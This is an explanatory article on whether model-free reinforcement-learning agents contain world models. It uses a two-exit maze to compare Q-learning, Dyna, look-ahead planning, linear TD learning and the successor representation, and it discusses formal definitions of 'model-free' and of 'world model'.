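# Do Model-Free Reinforcement-Learning Agents Have World Models?

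## Reinforcement learning with and without a model of the environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Researchers divide the algorithms into *model-based* ones, which have an explicit component that predicts what actions lead to, and *model-free* ones, which don't. These terms describe how a programmer set up the learning procedure. They don't fully describe the trained agent, because training can give a large neural network internal workings that nobody designed. Researchers disagree about whether those workings ever amount to a model of the environment, or to planning with one.

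### The basic quantities

At each step, the environment is in a *state* s and the agent takes an *action* a. The environment then moves to a next state s' and returns a number, the *reward*. The *transition function* P(s'|s,a), also called the dynamics, gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s'. The *reward function* R(s,a,s') gives the reward for taking action a in state s and ending up in s'. Together, these make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier states or actions.

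A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state, either as a fixed choice or as a set of probabilities. To compare policies, we need a single score for a whole stream of rewards. The score is usually a sum in which a reward that comes k steps later is multiplied by γ^k, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 called the *discount factor*. With γ = 0.9, each step of delay reduces a reward's contribution to the score by a tenth, so a shorter route to the same reward scores higher. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, also interprets the discount factor as an assumption that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at the next step.

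The *state value* V(s) is the discounted future reward that an agent can expect from state s onwards under a given policy. The *Q-value* Q(s,a) is the discounted future reward it can expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. An agent with the right Q-values only has to take the action with the largest one. If it has only state values, it must work out which state each action leads to. Jensen (2023) points out in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* that this requires a model that reaches at least one step ahead.

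Q-values of neighbouring states constrain one another, and the Bellman equation expresses how. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2023), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, write it with a reward that may depend on the state the agent arrives in:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\Big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'|s')\,Q^{\pi}(s',a')\Big]$$

Here π(a'|s') is the probability that the policy picks action a' in state s'. For the best possible policy, the average over next actions becomes a maximum:

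$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\Big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big]$$

The bracket holds the reward on arrival at s' plus the discounted value of the best action available there. The sum in front averages the bracket over all the states the action might lead to. A state that ends the run has a value of zero.

### A maze with two exits

A very small maze is enough to compare the two families. From the start S, the agent can go left to room A or right to room B. Each room has one way on: A leads to exit X, which pays a reward of 10 on arrival, and B leads to exit Y, which pays 1. The discount factor is 0.9. Four lines give the complete transition function and reward function:

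| State | Action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | left | A | 0 |
| S | right | B | 0 |
| A | on | X | 10 |
| B | on | Y | 1 |

Going left from S is worth 9 and going right is worth 0.9. An agent can reach these two numbers in two different ways.

### Learning the values from repeated runs

*Q-learning*, which Jensen traces to work by Christopher Watkins in 1989, gets there without the table above. The agent keeps a table of its own with one number for each state and action, all zero at first. After every real step it corrects one entry:

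$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\eta\Big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Big]$$

Here r is the reward just received, s' is the state the agent has reached, and the step size η controls how far the table entry moves. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a newer one, which combines the actual reward with the table's current value for the next state. The update does not include the transition function, because Q-learning uses the next state that actually occurred instead of averaging over all possible next states as the Bellman equation does.

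With a step size of 1, each update simply overwrites the old entry, and four runs through the maze are enough:

| Run | Route | Update after leaving S | Update after leaving the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | Q(S,left) = 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 | Q(A,on) = 10 |
| 2 | left | Q(S,left) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | Q(A,on) = 10 |
| 3 | right | Q(S,right) = 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 | Q(B,on) = 1 |
| 4 | right | Q(S,right) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | Q(B,on) = 1 |

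The first run changes nothing at S, because the entry for room A was still zero when the agent passed through. The second run carries the value back to S. In a corridor twenty steps long, this would take twenty runs. A smaller step size slows learning further. With a step size of one half, Q(S,left) is 0, 2.25, 4.5 and 6.19 after the first four runs to the left, and then gradually approaches 9. Small steps are still the right choice when an action's outcome depends partly on chance, because each entry must then average over many tries.

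Run 3 happens only if something makes the agent go right. After run 2 the table has a larger number for left, so an agent that always took the action with the larger number would never find out about Y. The common remedy is to have the agent take a random action a small fraction of the time. Murphy gives the conditions under which the method provably works: the values are stored in a table, the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, and the agent keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely.

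*Policy-gradient methods* are also model-free, but they adjust the policy directly. The policy outputs a probability for each action and has adjustable parameters, typically the weights of a neural network. The algorithm runs the current policy for a while and estimates the *advantage* of each action it took, which is the action's Q-value minus the value of the state. It then shifts the parameters to make actions with a positive advantage more probable. In the maze, a policy that goes left half the time has V(S) = 4.95, so the advantage is 4.05 for left and −4.05 for right, and the probability of going left rises.

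Too large a change can ruin the policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, a simple method for discouraging such changes that has since also been used to train language models. PPO compares the new probability of an action with the old one. Once a favourable change has moved that ratio more than a set margin away from 1, moving it further does not improve the training objective. With a margin of 0.2, the objective stops rewarding increases in the probability of going left in the maze at about 0.6, and the next round of runs starts from there. On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with this margin and −0.39 with nothing to discourage large changes, on a scale where a random policy scores 0. PPO usually trains an estimate of state values alongside the policy to help calculate advantages,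 but it has no component that predicts the next state.

### Calculating the values by looking ahead

An agent that has the transition function and the rewards can do the sum before it has taken a single step. Left leads to A for nothing, and A leads to X for 10, one step later:

$$Q(S,\text{left})=0+0.9\times 10=9$$

$$Q(S,\text{right})=0+0.9\times 1=0.9$$

Every transition in this maze is certain, so the sum in the Bellman equation has only one term. If the left door led to B one time in five, the sum would have two terms, and going left would be worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 7.38.

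Moerland and colleagues define a model as "reversible access" to the dynamics. An agent that has gone left in the real maze cannot undo that step to see where going right would have led, so it has to finish the run and start another. With a model, it can query any state and action, in any order and any number of times. The model may be given to the agent, like the rules of chess, or learned. In a small environment, the agent can learn a model by counting outcomes. It estimates the probability that an action leads from s to s' as the share of past tries of that action in s that led to s'.

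Looking ahead takes a lot of computation in larger environments, because the possibilities multiply with every step. With ten actions available at each step and no chance involved, there are a million different sequences of six actions. *Tree search* explores some of these possibilities when the agent has to choose an action. The program starts from the present state, follows possible actions and their predicted results to some depth, and uses stored value estimates for everything beyond. Monte Carlo tree search, a widely used version, runs many simulated continuations. At each branching it favors actions that have done well so far, with a bonus for those it has seldom tried. After a set number of simulations it picks the real action that came out best, and after the next real step it searches again. AlphaZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level, searches this way using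 the known rules of the game, while its successor MuZero learns the model it searches with. These are all examples of *decision-time planning*, in which the agent forms possible future action sequences and evaluates their predicted consequences before it acts.

An agent can also use a model before it has to choose an action, which Murphy calls background planning. In *Dyna*, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1990, the agent updates its Q-table after each real step exactly as in Q-learning, and also records in a model what the step led to. It then draws remembered states and actions, looks up the predicted result of each in the model, and applies the same Q-learning update to these simulated steps. In the maze, the agent needs only one real run to the left and one to the right. After the first run, the model contains both S → A and A → X, so a simulated step from S to A brings Q(S,left) to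 9 without another visit. The same happens for the right-hand side after the second run. When it has to choose, the agent looks up the values in its Q-table without searching.

Dyna also shows that the border between model-based and model-free methods is blurry. Many model-free agents store past transitions and train on them repeatedly. One is the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari games from screen images. Murphy notes that in a small deterministic environment, drawing one step from Dyna's model at a state the agent has visited is equivalent to replaying a stored transition. Moerland and colleagues call the line between the two approaches thin, though by convention DQN still counts as model-free.

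Searching a learned model takes less experience than learning stored values, but more computation when the agent has to act. Jensen compared a Q-learner, which relies on stored values, with an agent that learned a model and searched it, in a small grid world with a cliff along the direct route to the goal. The searching agent needed fewer attempts to find a good path, but used much more computing time for the same number of attempts.

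### The same numbers from two agents

In the current maze, both agents assign 9 to left and 0.9 to right, so both go left. The Q-learner's finished table has the same four rows as the description of the maze, with a value in each, but no column for the next state. It therefore does not record that left leads to A. The missing information does not harm the agent's behaviour unless the maze changes.

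One can check a four-row table by reading it. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network that takes in a state, perhaps a screen image, and outputs a Q-value or a probability for each action. The network has to give sensible outputs for states it has never encountered, and its inner layers compute whatever intermediate quantities training favours. The Q-learning error has no term for predicting the next state, so training neither requires nor prevents such predictions. A network might estimate values better if it also worked out what each action would lead to. Whether that would count as a world model depends partly on how one defines the term.

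The two calculations give the same numbers, but one uses only experience and the other uses knowledge of how the maze is connected. What does the agent that learns only from experience lack, and would a large network trained in the same way lack it too?

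## What it can mean to say that an agent has a world model

People use "model-free" to describe a training algorithm, the quantities it stores, the behaviour it produces, and the finished network. The Q-learner in the maze is model-free in its algorithm and what it stores, but as long as the maze stays the same, it behaves just like an agent that looks ahead. With a deep network, we also can't tell what the trained layers compute from the name of the training algorithm.

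### Two formal definitions of a model-free algorithm

Theorists need an exact definition of "model-free" to prove what model-free algorithms can and can't do. *PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Strehl, Li and colleagues, 2006) defines the term by memory use. In an environment with N states and K actions, a full transition table has N²K entries, one for each combination of state, action and next state. An algorithm is model-free if its memory always grows more slowly than N²K. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, the transition table has 4 million entries and a Q-table has 4,000.

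Strehl and colleagues call the definition "somewhat unintuitive", but it let them answer the open question of whether an agent needs enough experience to estimate the whole transition table before it can act well. Their algorithm, Delayed Q-learning, stores a Q-value and a few counters for each state and action. All Q-values start at the highest possible number, and the algorithm lowers one only after it has collected a batch of tries. Actions that the agent has seldom tried therefore keep high Q-values, so it tries them. Strehl and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the number of steps on which this agent acts clearly worse than the best policy grows roughly with NK. The best earlier guarantee, for algorithms that learn a model, grew with N²K.

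Memory is only a rough guide to whether an algorithm has a model, though. In a deterministic environment, Dyna can store one next state for each state and action. That takes NK entries, so Dyna counts as model-free even though it has an explicit model. A Q-learner that stores every transition it experiences eventually needs more than N²K entries and no longer counts as model-free.

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes*, object that the memory criterion suits only tabular problems. They define "model-free" by the information an algorithm has about each state. A model-free algorithm has a set of candidate Q-functions or policies, and its only information about a state is the list of numbers that these candidates assign to the actions there. It therefore can't distinguish two states that have the same list.

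This can make learning exponentially slower. The example in their proof works like a combination lock. The agent makes a series of two-way choices, and only one sequence earns a reward. The final state shows which choices were wrong. An algorithm that has access to the final state and is given the general form of the dynamics can work out the whole combination after one run. An algorithm that has access only to Q-values gets a list of zeros after every wrong sequence, so it can rule out only that sequence. With ten choices, there are 1,024 sequences to try.

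The disadvantage depends heavily on the set of candidates. Sun and colleagues show that adding candidates for other reward functions makes the final state readable again. In a small environment where the set includes every possible Q-function, the definition excludes nothing at all. For each state, there is a candidate with the value 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else, so the list of numbers identifies the state exactly. The two definitions then classify four familiar algorithms as follows:

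| Algorithm in a small deterministic environment | By memory | By access to states |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | model-free | model-free |
| Q-learning that keeps all past transitions | not model-free | model-free |
| Dyna with one stored next state per state and action | model-free | model-free |
| Search in a full transition table | not model-free | model-free |

Both definitions limit what an algorithm can store or see while it learns, but not what a network's hidden layers come to encode. Ordinary gradient training of a Q-network is model-free under Sun and colleagues' definition, because one can estimate the gradient from Q-values alone by changing each weight slightly. It would still be model-free if the hidden layers contained a detailed map.

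### From encoding the state to using a model

A trained agent can have a *state representation*, which is internal activity that encodes how the world is now but not how actions would change it. Suppose a network for the maze has one hidden unit that is active in room A and another that is active in room B, and its discount factor is 0, so that only the immediate reward counts. Its Q-values are then 0 for both doors at the start, 10 in room A and 1 in room B. These values would still be correct if someone swapped the doors so that left led to B. The network encodes which room the agent is in, but nobody could work out from its Q-values where the doors lead.

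A *recoverable model* is a transition function that an outside procedure can compute from the agent's values or choices. In the maze, with a discount factor of 0.9, Q(S,left) is 9, which is 0.9 times the 10 in room A. Someone who knows the discount factor, and knows that each door leads to one of the rooms and gives no reward, can compare these numbers and infer that left leads to A. The Q-learner never makes this comparison itself.

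A *represented model* is a transition function encoded in the agent's own activations or weights in a form that a simple map can read. Researchers often take "simple" to mean linear, which here means a weighted sum of numbers compared with a threshold. The Q-table fails this test. Imagine four versions of the maze, in which either exit may pay the 10 and left may lead to either room:

| Exit that pays 10 | Left leads to | Q(A,on) | Q(B,on) | Q(S,left) | Q(S,right) |
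|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0.9 |
| X | B | 10 | 1 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Y | A | 1 | 10 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Y | B | 1 | 10 | 9 | 0.9 |

The four Q-values average 5.5, 5.5, 4.95 and 4.95 both in the two mazes where left leads to A and in the two where left leads to B. Any weighted sum of the Q-values therefore has the same average in both pairs, so no threshold on that sum can separate them. A small network with a hidden layer could separate them. Whether an agent has a represented model depends partly on how complex we allow the map to be.

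A *used model* is a represented model that the agent's choices causally depend on. A network could have a hidden unit that is active exactly when left leads to A but has no connection to the output. Anyone could read the unit, but switching it on or off would not change the agent's choices. The agent that looks ahead in the maze does use its model. If someone swaps the two rooms in its transition table, it calculates 0.9 for left and 9 for right, and goes right instead of left.

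Dyna is an awkward case because it uses its model between choices but not while making one. Swapping the rooms in its model has no effect on its next choice, which it looks up in the Q-table. The choice changes only after enough simulated steps have changed the Q-values. Even an agent that consults a model while choosing may not be planning, since decision-time planning also involves forming and evaluating sequences of actions.

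### Two definitions of a world model

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) calls the meaning of "world model" "surprisingly ambiguous" and adopts a broad definition. It covers anything an agent has learned about its environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps the agent understand, predict or decide. A network that only encodes which room the agent is in would qualify. Other researchers have proposed narrower definitions, and an experiment could show that a given network does not meet them.

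Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, look for the model in a network's hidden activity. One of their examples is a robot vacuum cleaner. A camera turns the living room into images, and a network turns the images into motor commands. A hidden layer contains a world model if a simple function can turn its activity into a simplified description of the room, such as the robot's position on a floor plan. In symbols:

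$$g\big(f_1(\alpha(w))\big)=\varphi(w)$$

Here w is the state of the world, α is the camera, and f₁ is the part of the network up to the hidden layer. The function g reads the hidden activity, and φ gives the position that really corresponds to w. In practice g is often a *linear probe*, which researchers fit to the activity and then test on new examples. Both g and φ have to be simple. Otherwise g could compute the position itself, and we would learn little about the network from its success.

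Many trivial cases would still pass, so Li and colleagues add further conditions. The model is *learned* only if no equally simple function can read it from the input. If the screen already displays the robot's position, finding that position in a hidden layer does not show that the network learned it. The input can also contain information that it does not display directly. Floris Takens proved that a series of measurements of one quantity in a system with n variables typically determines the state of the whole system, up to a smooth transformation, once the series has 2n + 1 entries. A network that receives a long enough history may therefore already have the full state in its input, in a transformed form.

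The model is *emergent* only if no equally simple function can compute it from the output. A Q-network has to output the value of going left, so a hidden layer that encodes that value is unsurprising.

A model is *causal* if it also accounts for some varying aspect of the output. For example, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and one of its neurons tracked whether the review was positive or negative. The network wrote negative text when they fixed this neuron at 0 and positive text when they fixed it at 1. The neuron is causal but not *complete*, because it doesn't determine which character comes next. Li and colleagues also allow for *local* models, which work only in some situations, and for approximate ones. A network may combine a partial model with rules of thumb, as one trained on the board game Othello seems to do.

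These conditions are demanding, but they concern only the present state. Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions to future work. An agent could meet them all by encoding its position without encoding where any door leads.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, start from the effects of actions. For them a world model is any approximation of the transition function with a bounded error:

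$$|\hat P(s'|s,a)-P(s'|s,a)|\le\varepsilon$$

Richens and colleagues explicitly contrast this approximation with representations of the state alone. The bound ε needs to be small, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and any table of them would satisfy a bound of 1. They prove that a procedure can compute the approximation from the choices of an agent that is competent at a wide enough range of goals, without looking at its hidden layers, and they conclude that such an agent must have learned a world model.

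The two groups therefore disagree about what a world model has to describe and where it has to be. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a long list. Li and colleagues see no point in saying that this program has a model of the game, however accurate its predictions are. For Richens and colleagues, the internal workings don't matter, so on their view a huge lookup table of choices would contain a world model if the choices were good enough for enough different goals.

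Richens and colleagues have a good argument that the information comes from the agent. Their procedure is the same for every agent and environment that meets their assumptions, and its only input is the agent's policy. Any information it recovers about a particular environment must therefore come from the policy. But the procedure also gives the agent many carefully chosen goals and combines its responses, which the agent may never do for itself. The same problem arises when g is complicated. The argument supports the claim that a model can be recovered from the agent, but showing that the agent represents or uses a model requires evidence from inside the agent.

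### The world as its own best model

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, doubted that intelligent behaviour needs such models. As Richens and colleagues recount, Brooks argued in the 1991 essay *Intelligence without representation* that the world is its own best model, so an agent that can look at its surroundings at any time doesn't need to keep a copy of them. Earlier mobile robots had worked from detailed internal descriptions, and they depended on carefully prepared rooms with plain walls and painted blocks.

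Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory, was built to find soda cans in ordinary offices and bring them back to where it started. It kept no internal state for longer than three seconds, and its control modules did not communicate with each other internally. When the robot stopped in front of a can, the arm module detected that the wheels were still and began to reach. When something came between the fingers, the hand closed. If a person handed Herbert a can, it carried on as if it had found the can itself. Herbert seemed to observers to be planning paths and building maps, but it did neither.

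Herbert is a good reason not to infer a world model from competent behaviour alone, but its success doesn't mean that models are useless. Brooks objected to a central, complete description of the world for a separate planner to work on, not to every kind of model. Toto, another robot from the laboratory, built a map of landmarks and used it to find short routes.

The maze shows a case where observing the world can't replace having a model. At the start, the agent can't see into either room, and once it has gone left to look, it is too late to go right. Experience from earlier runs can make up for what the agent can't see, but only if the doors still lead to the same rooms.

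### A memory of past transitions

DQN stores past transitions in a *replay buffer*. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019) compares such a buffer with a learned model, defining a model as a function that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a next state. Looking up a stored transition does this for any state and action in the buffer. If a learned model reproduced the stored transitions perfectly, and the agent used it only from stored states, the training updates would be indistinguishable from those of replay.

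An imperfect model used in the same way should then do no better than the buffer. van Hasselt and colleagues tested this on Atari games, where Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues had reported very efficient learning from an agent with a learned model of the screen. In a like-for-like comparison, Rainbow, an improved version of DQN that uses replay, scored higher with less experience and less computation. A learned model may also predict states that could never occur, and training on these can make the value estimates grow without limit. Replay uses only transitions that happened, although it can also be unstable.

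The buffer is more limited when the agent has to look ahead. It has no entry for a state the agent has never visited, and in a rich environment it will hardly ever contain the exact current state. Even if it does, it usually contains only what followed last time. A learned model can generalise to new states and to actions the agent didn't take. In a grid world of four connected rooms, van Hasselt and colleagues gave a Q-learner a learned transition table and let it search ahead from its current position before each move. Deeper search reduced the number of steps it needed to complete 100 runs.

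During training, DQN has a replay buffer, a readable record of what some actions led to, and changing that record would change what DQN learns. This is close to a used model, although the buffer covers only past experience and is stored outside the network's activations and weights. Deleting the buffer after training does not change the network's choices. The buffer is therefore evidence about the training system, but not about whether the finished network has a model.

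### When both kinds of learning give the same weights

*An Analysis of Linear Models, Linear Value-Function Approximation, and Feature Selection* (Parr, Li and colleagues, 2008) proves that in one setting, a model-free and a model-based method reach the same values. The model-free method, linear temporal-difference learning, describes each state by a few numbers, called features, and estimates the state's value as a weighted sum of them. Like Q-learning, it moves each estimate towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The model-based method uses the same features to fit a linear model that predicts the reward and the next state's features under a fixed policy. It then calculates the values that would be correct if this model were true.

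A single feature is enough to see how this works. Let the agent in the maze always go left, and let the feature be 1 at the start, 2 in room A and 0 at the exit. The model multiplies the current feature by a number p to predict the next feature, and by a number r to predict the reward. The best fit, by least squares, is

$$p=\frac{1\times 2+2\times 0}{1^2+2^2}=0.4\qquad r=\frac{1\times 0+2\times 10}{1^2+2^2}=4$$

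In this model, each unit of the feature earns 4 now, and 0.4 units remain at the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total value per unit is

$$w=\frac{4}{1-0.9\times 0.4}=6.25$$

Temporal-difference learning settles on the same weight without calculating p or r. With a weight of 6.25, the estimates are 6.25 at the start and 12.5 in room A. The targets are 0.9 × 12.5 = 11.25 for the start and 10 for room A. The weight that best fits these targets is (1 × 11.25 + 2 × 10)/5, which is 6.25 again, so learning stops.

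With several features, p becomes a matrix P_Φ and r a vector r_Φ. Parr and colleagues substitute the least-squares formulas for both and obtain the solution of temporal-difference learning:

$$w=(I-\gamma P_\Phi)^{-1}r_\Phi=(\Phi^{\top}\Phi-\gamma\,\Phi^{\top}P\,\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^{\top}R$$

Here Φ lists the features of every state, P contains the transition probabilities under the policy, R lists the expected rewards, and I is the identity matrix.

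The model-free learner's weight of 6.25 doesn't determine p and r. A model with p = 0 and r = 6.25 gives the same weight, so nobody could recover the original model from the weight alone. This is a reason to doubt that the learner has an implicit model.

The linear model can also be very inaccurate. In the example, it predicts a feature of 0.4 after the start, but the true feature is 2. Accurate values don't guarantee a better model. Suppose the feature is 9 at the start and 10 in room A, which are the correct values of those states. The weight is then exactly 1, so both value estimates are right, but the model predicts a feature of about 5 after room A, when the true feature is 0. Parr and colleagues point out that in such a case, the errors in the predicted reward and in the predicted features cancel.

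Even an accurate model of this kind describes only what happens under one policy. If the agent always goes left, the model contains nothing about the room on the right. Parr and colleagues extend the theorem to Q-values, where the features describe an action as well as a state, but in that model the agent still follows the given policy from the next step onwards.

van Hasselt and colleagues caution that such equivalences hold for linear prediction, and don't carry over straightforwardly to nonlinear networks or to learning which actions are best. The theorem therefore can't establish that a deep Q-network contains a model. It does mean that two people could train the same linear value function, one with a model and one without, and nobody could tell from the finished weights which was which.

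## The successor representation

The weight of 6.25 in the linear example did not reveal the model because it is the product of two numbers, an immediate reward of 4 and a multiplier of 1.5625 that adds up the discounted future. If the learner stored the multiplier separately, anyone who knew the discount factor of 0.9 could solve 1/(1 − 0.9p) = 1.5625 to get p = 0.4.

The *successor representation* makes this separation for a whole environment. The agent stores a table of how often it will visit each state, with later visits discounted, and a separate list of each state's reward. Dayan (1993) introduced it in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* to help a learner decide which states to treat as similar. The proposal was to treat two states as similar if similar states follow them. Two places can be close together on a map but take a long time to travel between because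 a wall separates them. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) uses a maze of this kind to show that map coordinates are a poor measure of closeness.

### Counting future visits

The table M has a row for each state and action, and a column for each state that the agent might visit later:

$$M^{\pi}(s,a;\tilde s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbb{1}[s_{t+1}=\tilde s]\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\;a_0=a\Big]$$

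The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 if the agent is in state s̃ at that step and 0 otherwise. The expectation 𝔼 averages over chance and over the actions that the policy picks after the first one. Counting starts at the next step, so a visit there counts 1, a visit one step later counts γ, and so on. Some papers also count the present state, which changes the formulas slightly. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two-exit maze gives this table:

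| State and action | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to X | Visits to Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, left | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| S, right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| A, on | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

To get a Q-value, the agent multiplies each expected visit by the reward for arriving in that state, and adds up the results. In the maze, the sum has four terms:

$$Q(s,a)=M(s,a;A)\,R(A)+M(s,a;B)\,R(B)+M(s,a;X)\,R(X)+M(s,a;Y)\,R(Y)$$

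Left is worth 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and right is worth 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, as before. *Accelerating Learning in Constructive Predictive Frameworks with the Successor Representation* (2018) points out that the same table also works for any other quantity that depends on the state. With a list of how much energy it uses in each state, the agent could predict its energy use without learning anything new about the maze.

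The agent can learn M without a transition table. After each real step from s to s', it corrects the whole row for the action it took, one column at a time:

$$M(s,a;\tilde s)\leftarrow M(s,a;\tilde s)+\eta\Big[\mathbb{1}[s'=\tilde s]+\gamma M(s',a';\tilde s)-M(s,a;\tilde s)\Big]$$

The action a' is the one the agent takes next. The rule has the form of a Q-value update, but uses a 1 for arriving in s̃ instead of the reward. Each column of M is a set of Q-values for a task that gives a reward of 1 in a single state and 0 elsewhere. Learning therefore spreads backwards at the same pace as in Q-learning. With a step size of 1, M(S,left;X) is still 0 after the first run to the left and reaches 0.9 after the second.

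It isn't obvious whether to call this learning model-free. The update needs no one-step model, but its errors concern predicted states. Researchers usually associate such errors with model-based learning, as *A neurally plausible model learns successor representations in partially observable environments* (2019) notes. The table also has N²K entries for N states and K actions, as many as a full transition table, so the algorithm is not model-free under Strehl and colleagues' memory definition. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) compares M to stored answers to certain questions about the future. With a transition table and enough computing time, an agent could answer almost any such question. With M, it can answer only questions about how often it will visit each state under one policy, but it can look up the answers immediately.

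### Changing the rewards or the transitions

A *revaluation test* changes the rewards or transitions in one part of a task and checks whether the agent changes its choices in other parts before it has any new experience in them. The maze is large enough to compare a Q-learner, an agent with a successor table, and a planner that looks ahead in a transition table. All three use a step size of 1, have learned the original maze, and go left.

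Suppose the reward at X changes from 10 to 0. We put each agent in room A, let it walk on to X, and then return it to the start. The Q-learner has changed Q(A,on) to 0, but Q(S,left) is still 9, so it goes left. It needs another run through the left door to correct that entry. The successor agent has changed one number in its list of rewards. It now calculates 0.9 × 0 = 0 for left and 0.9 for right, and goes right on its first attempt, as does the planner.

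Next we restore the original rewards and tables but swap the exits, so that A leads to Y and B leads to X. We put each agent in A and in B and let it walk on from there, but never let it pass through the doors at the start. The planner replaces two rows of its transition table, calculates 0.9 for left and 9 for right, and goes right. The successor agent corrects its rows for A and B, but its rows for S still predict X after left and Y after right, so it goes left and reaches Y, where the reward is 1.

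| Agent | Values of left and right when X pays 0 | Choice | Values of left and right when the exits swap | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learner | 9 and 0.9 | left | 9 and 0.9 | left |
| Successor agent | 0 and 0.9 | right | 9 and 0.9 | left |
| Planner | 0 and 0.9 | right | 0.9 and 9 | right |

The successor agent makes this mistake even though its table already has the information it needs. One row shows that left leads to A, and another shows that A now leads to Y. But the agent combines rows only when it updates the table after a step, not when it chooses an action.

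Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, found the same pattern in simulated mazes based on Edward Tolman's experiments with rodents. In one task, the agent wandered at random, and the experimenters then placed it repeatedly at a spot with a new reward. On its first attempt from the starting position, it took the shortest route to the reward. In another task, a barrier blocked the route the agent had learned, and the agent encountered the barrier only from the neighbouring square. It still headed for the barrier when it was back at the starting position. Russek and colleagues report that no parameter setting let an agent pass a test it had failed in their simulations.

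Their agents could also look one step ahead, because they stored a value for each location and compared the neighbouring values before moving. This would let them choose correctly after the swap in the two-exit maze, since the row for room A is already up to date. In the simulated maze, the barrier was too far from the start for looking one step ahead to help.

### Changes that require a new policy

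The successor agent can fail to adapt even to a change in reward if the best response requires a different choice later. Suppose room B has a second way out, to an exit Z that pays nothing, and the agent has settled on going from B to Y. Its row for going right at the start then predicts visits to Y but none to Z. If we now put a reward of 20 at Z and let the agent find it, the agent updates its list of rewards, but when it evaluates going right at the start, it multiplies the 20 by zero expected visits. It still goes left for a value of 9, although going right and then to Z would be worth 18. If we put the agent in room B, it would go to Z, because its row for that way out predicts a visit to Z.

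Recomputing the table does not solve this problem if the agent assumes it will keep following its old policy. Russek and colleagues tested an agent that learned one-step transitions and used them to recompute its successor table before every choice. The agent avoided the barrier but still ignored a larger reward off its usual route.

Replay makes the differences between the agents much harder to see. After the exits swap, the successor agent only has to replay an old step from S to A. The update combines that step with the new row for A, and the row for going left now predicts Y. A Q-learner that replays the same step lowers Q(S,left) to 0.9. Russek and colleagues built a successor agent that replayed past steps between choices, each time assuming the best next action instead of the one it had actually taken. With enough replay (10,000 remembered steps in the task with the larger reward),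 it passed every test. A Q-learner with enough replay did too:

| Simulated agent | New reward | Blocked route | Larger reward off the usual route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values, no replay | fails | fails | fails |
| Stored successor table, no replay | passes | fails | fails |
| Successor table recomputed for the old policy | passes | passes | fails |
| Stored values, ample replay | passes | passes | passes |
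| Stored successor table, ample replay | passes | passes | passes |
| Full planner | passes | passes | passes |

With too little replay, the two replaying agents revert to the results in the first two rows. Correct choices in all three tasks are therefore weak evidence that an agent searched ahead when it chose, because it could have updated its stored values beforehand. Russek and colleagues suggest varying the rest periods or adding distracting tasks to distinguish searching ahead from earlier updating. Like the successor agent, people have difficulty with changed transitions and policies, according to *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*.

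### Getting the transition function back

The successor agent never calculates one-step transition probabilities, but somebody with access to its table can. To see how, average the rows for each state over the policy's actions, so that M becomes a square matrix with one row and one column per state. Let T be the policy's transition matrix, whose entries give the probability of moving from one state to another in a single step. Two steps correspond to T², three to T³, and so on. Carvalho and colleagues add up the discounted series:

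$$M=T+\gamma T^2+\gamma^2T^3+\dots=T(I-\gamma T)^{-1}$$

It follows that I + γM equals (I − γT)⁻¹, and solving for T gives

$$T=(I+\gamma M)^{-1}M$$

Take an agent in the maze that always goes left. It only ever encounters S, A and X, so in that order the matrices are

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0.9\\0&0&1\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad (I+\gamma M)^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.9&0\\0&1&-0.9\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad T=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0&1\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

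In the top row, the formula takes the expected visits from S and subtracts 0.9 times the expected visits from A. This removes the 0.9 visits to X, which all come from passing through A, and leaves only the single step from S to A.

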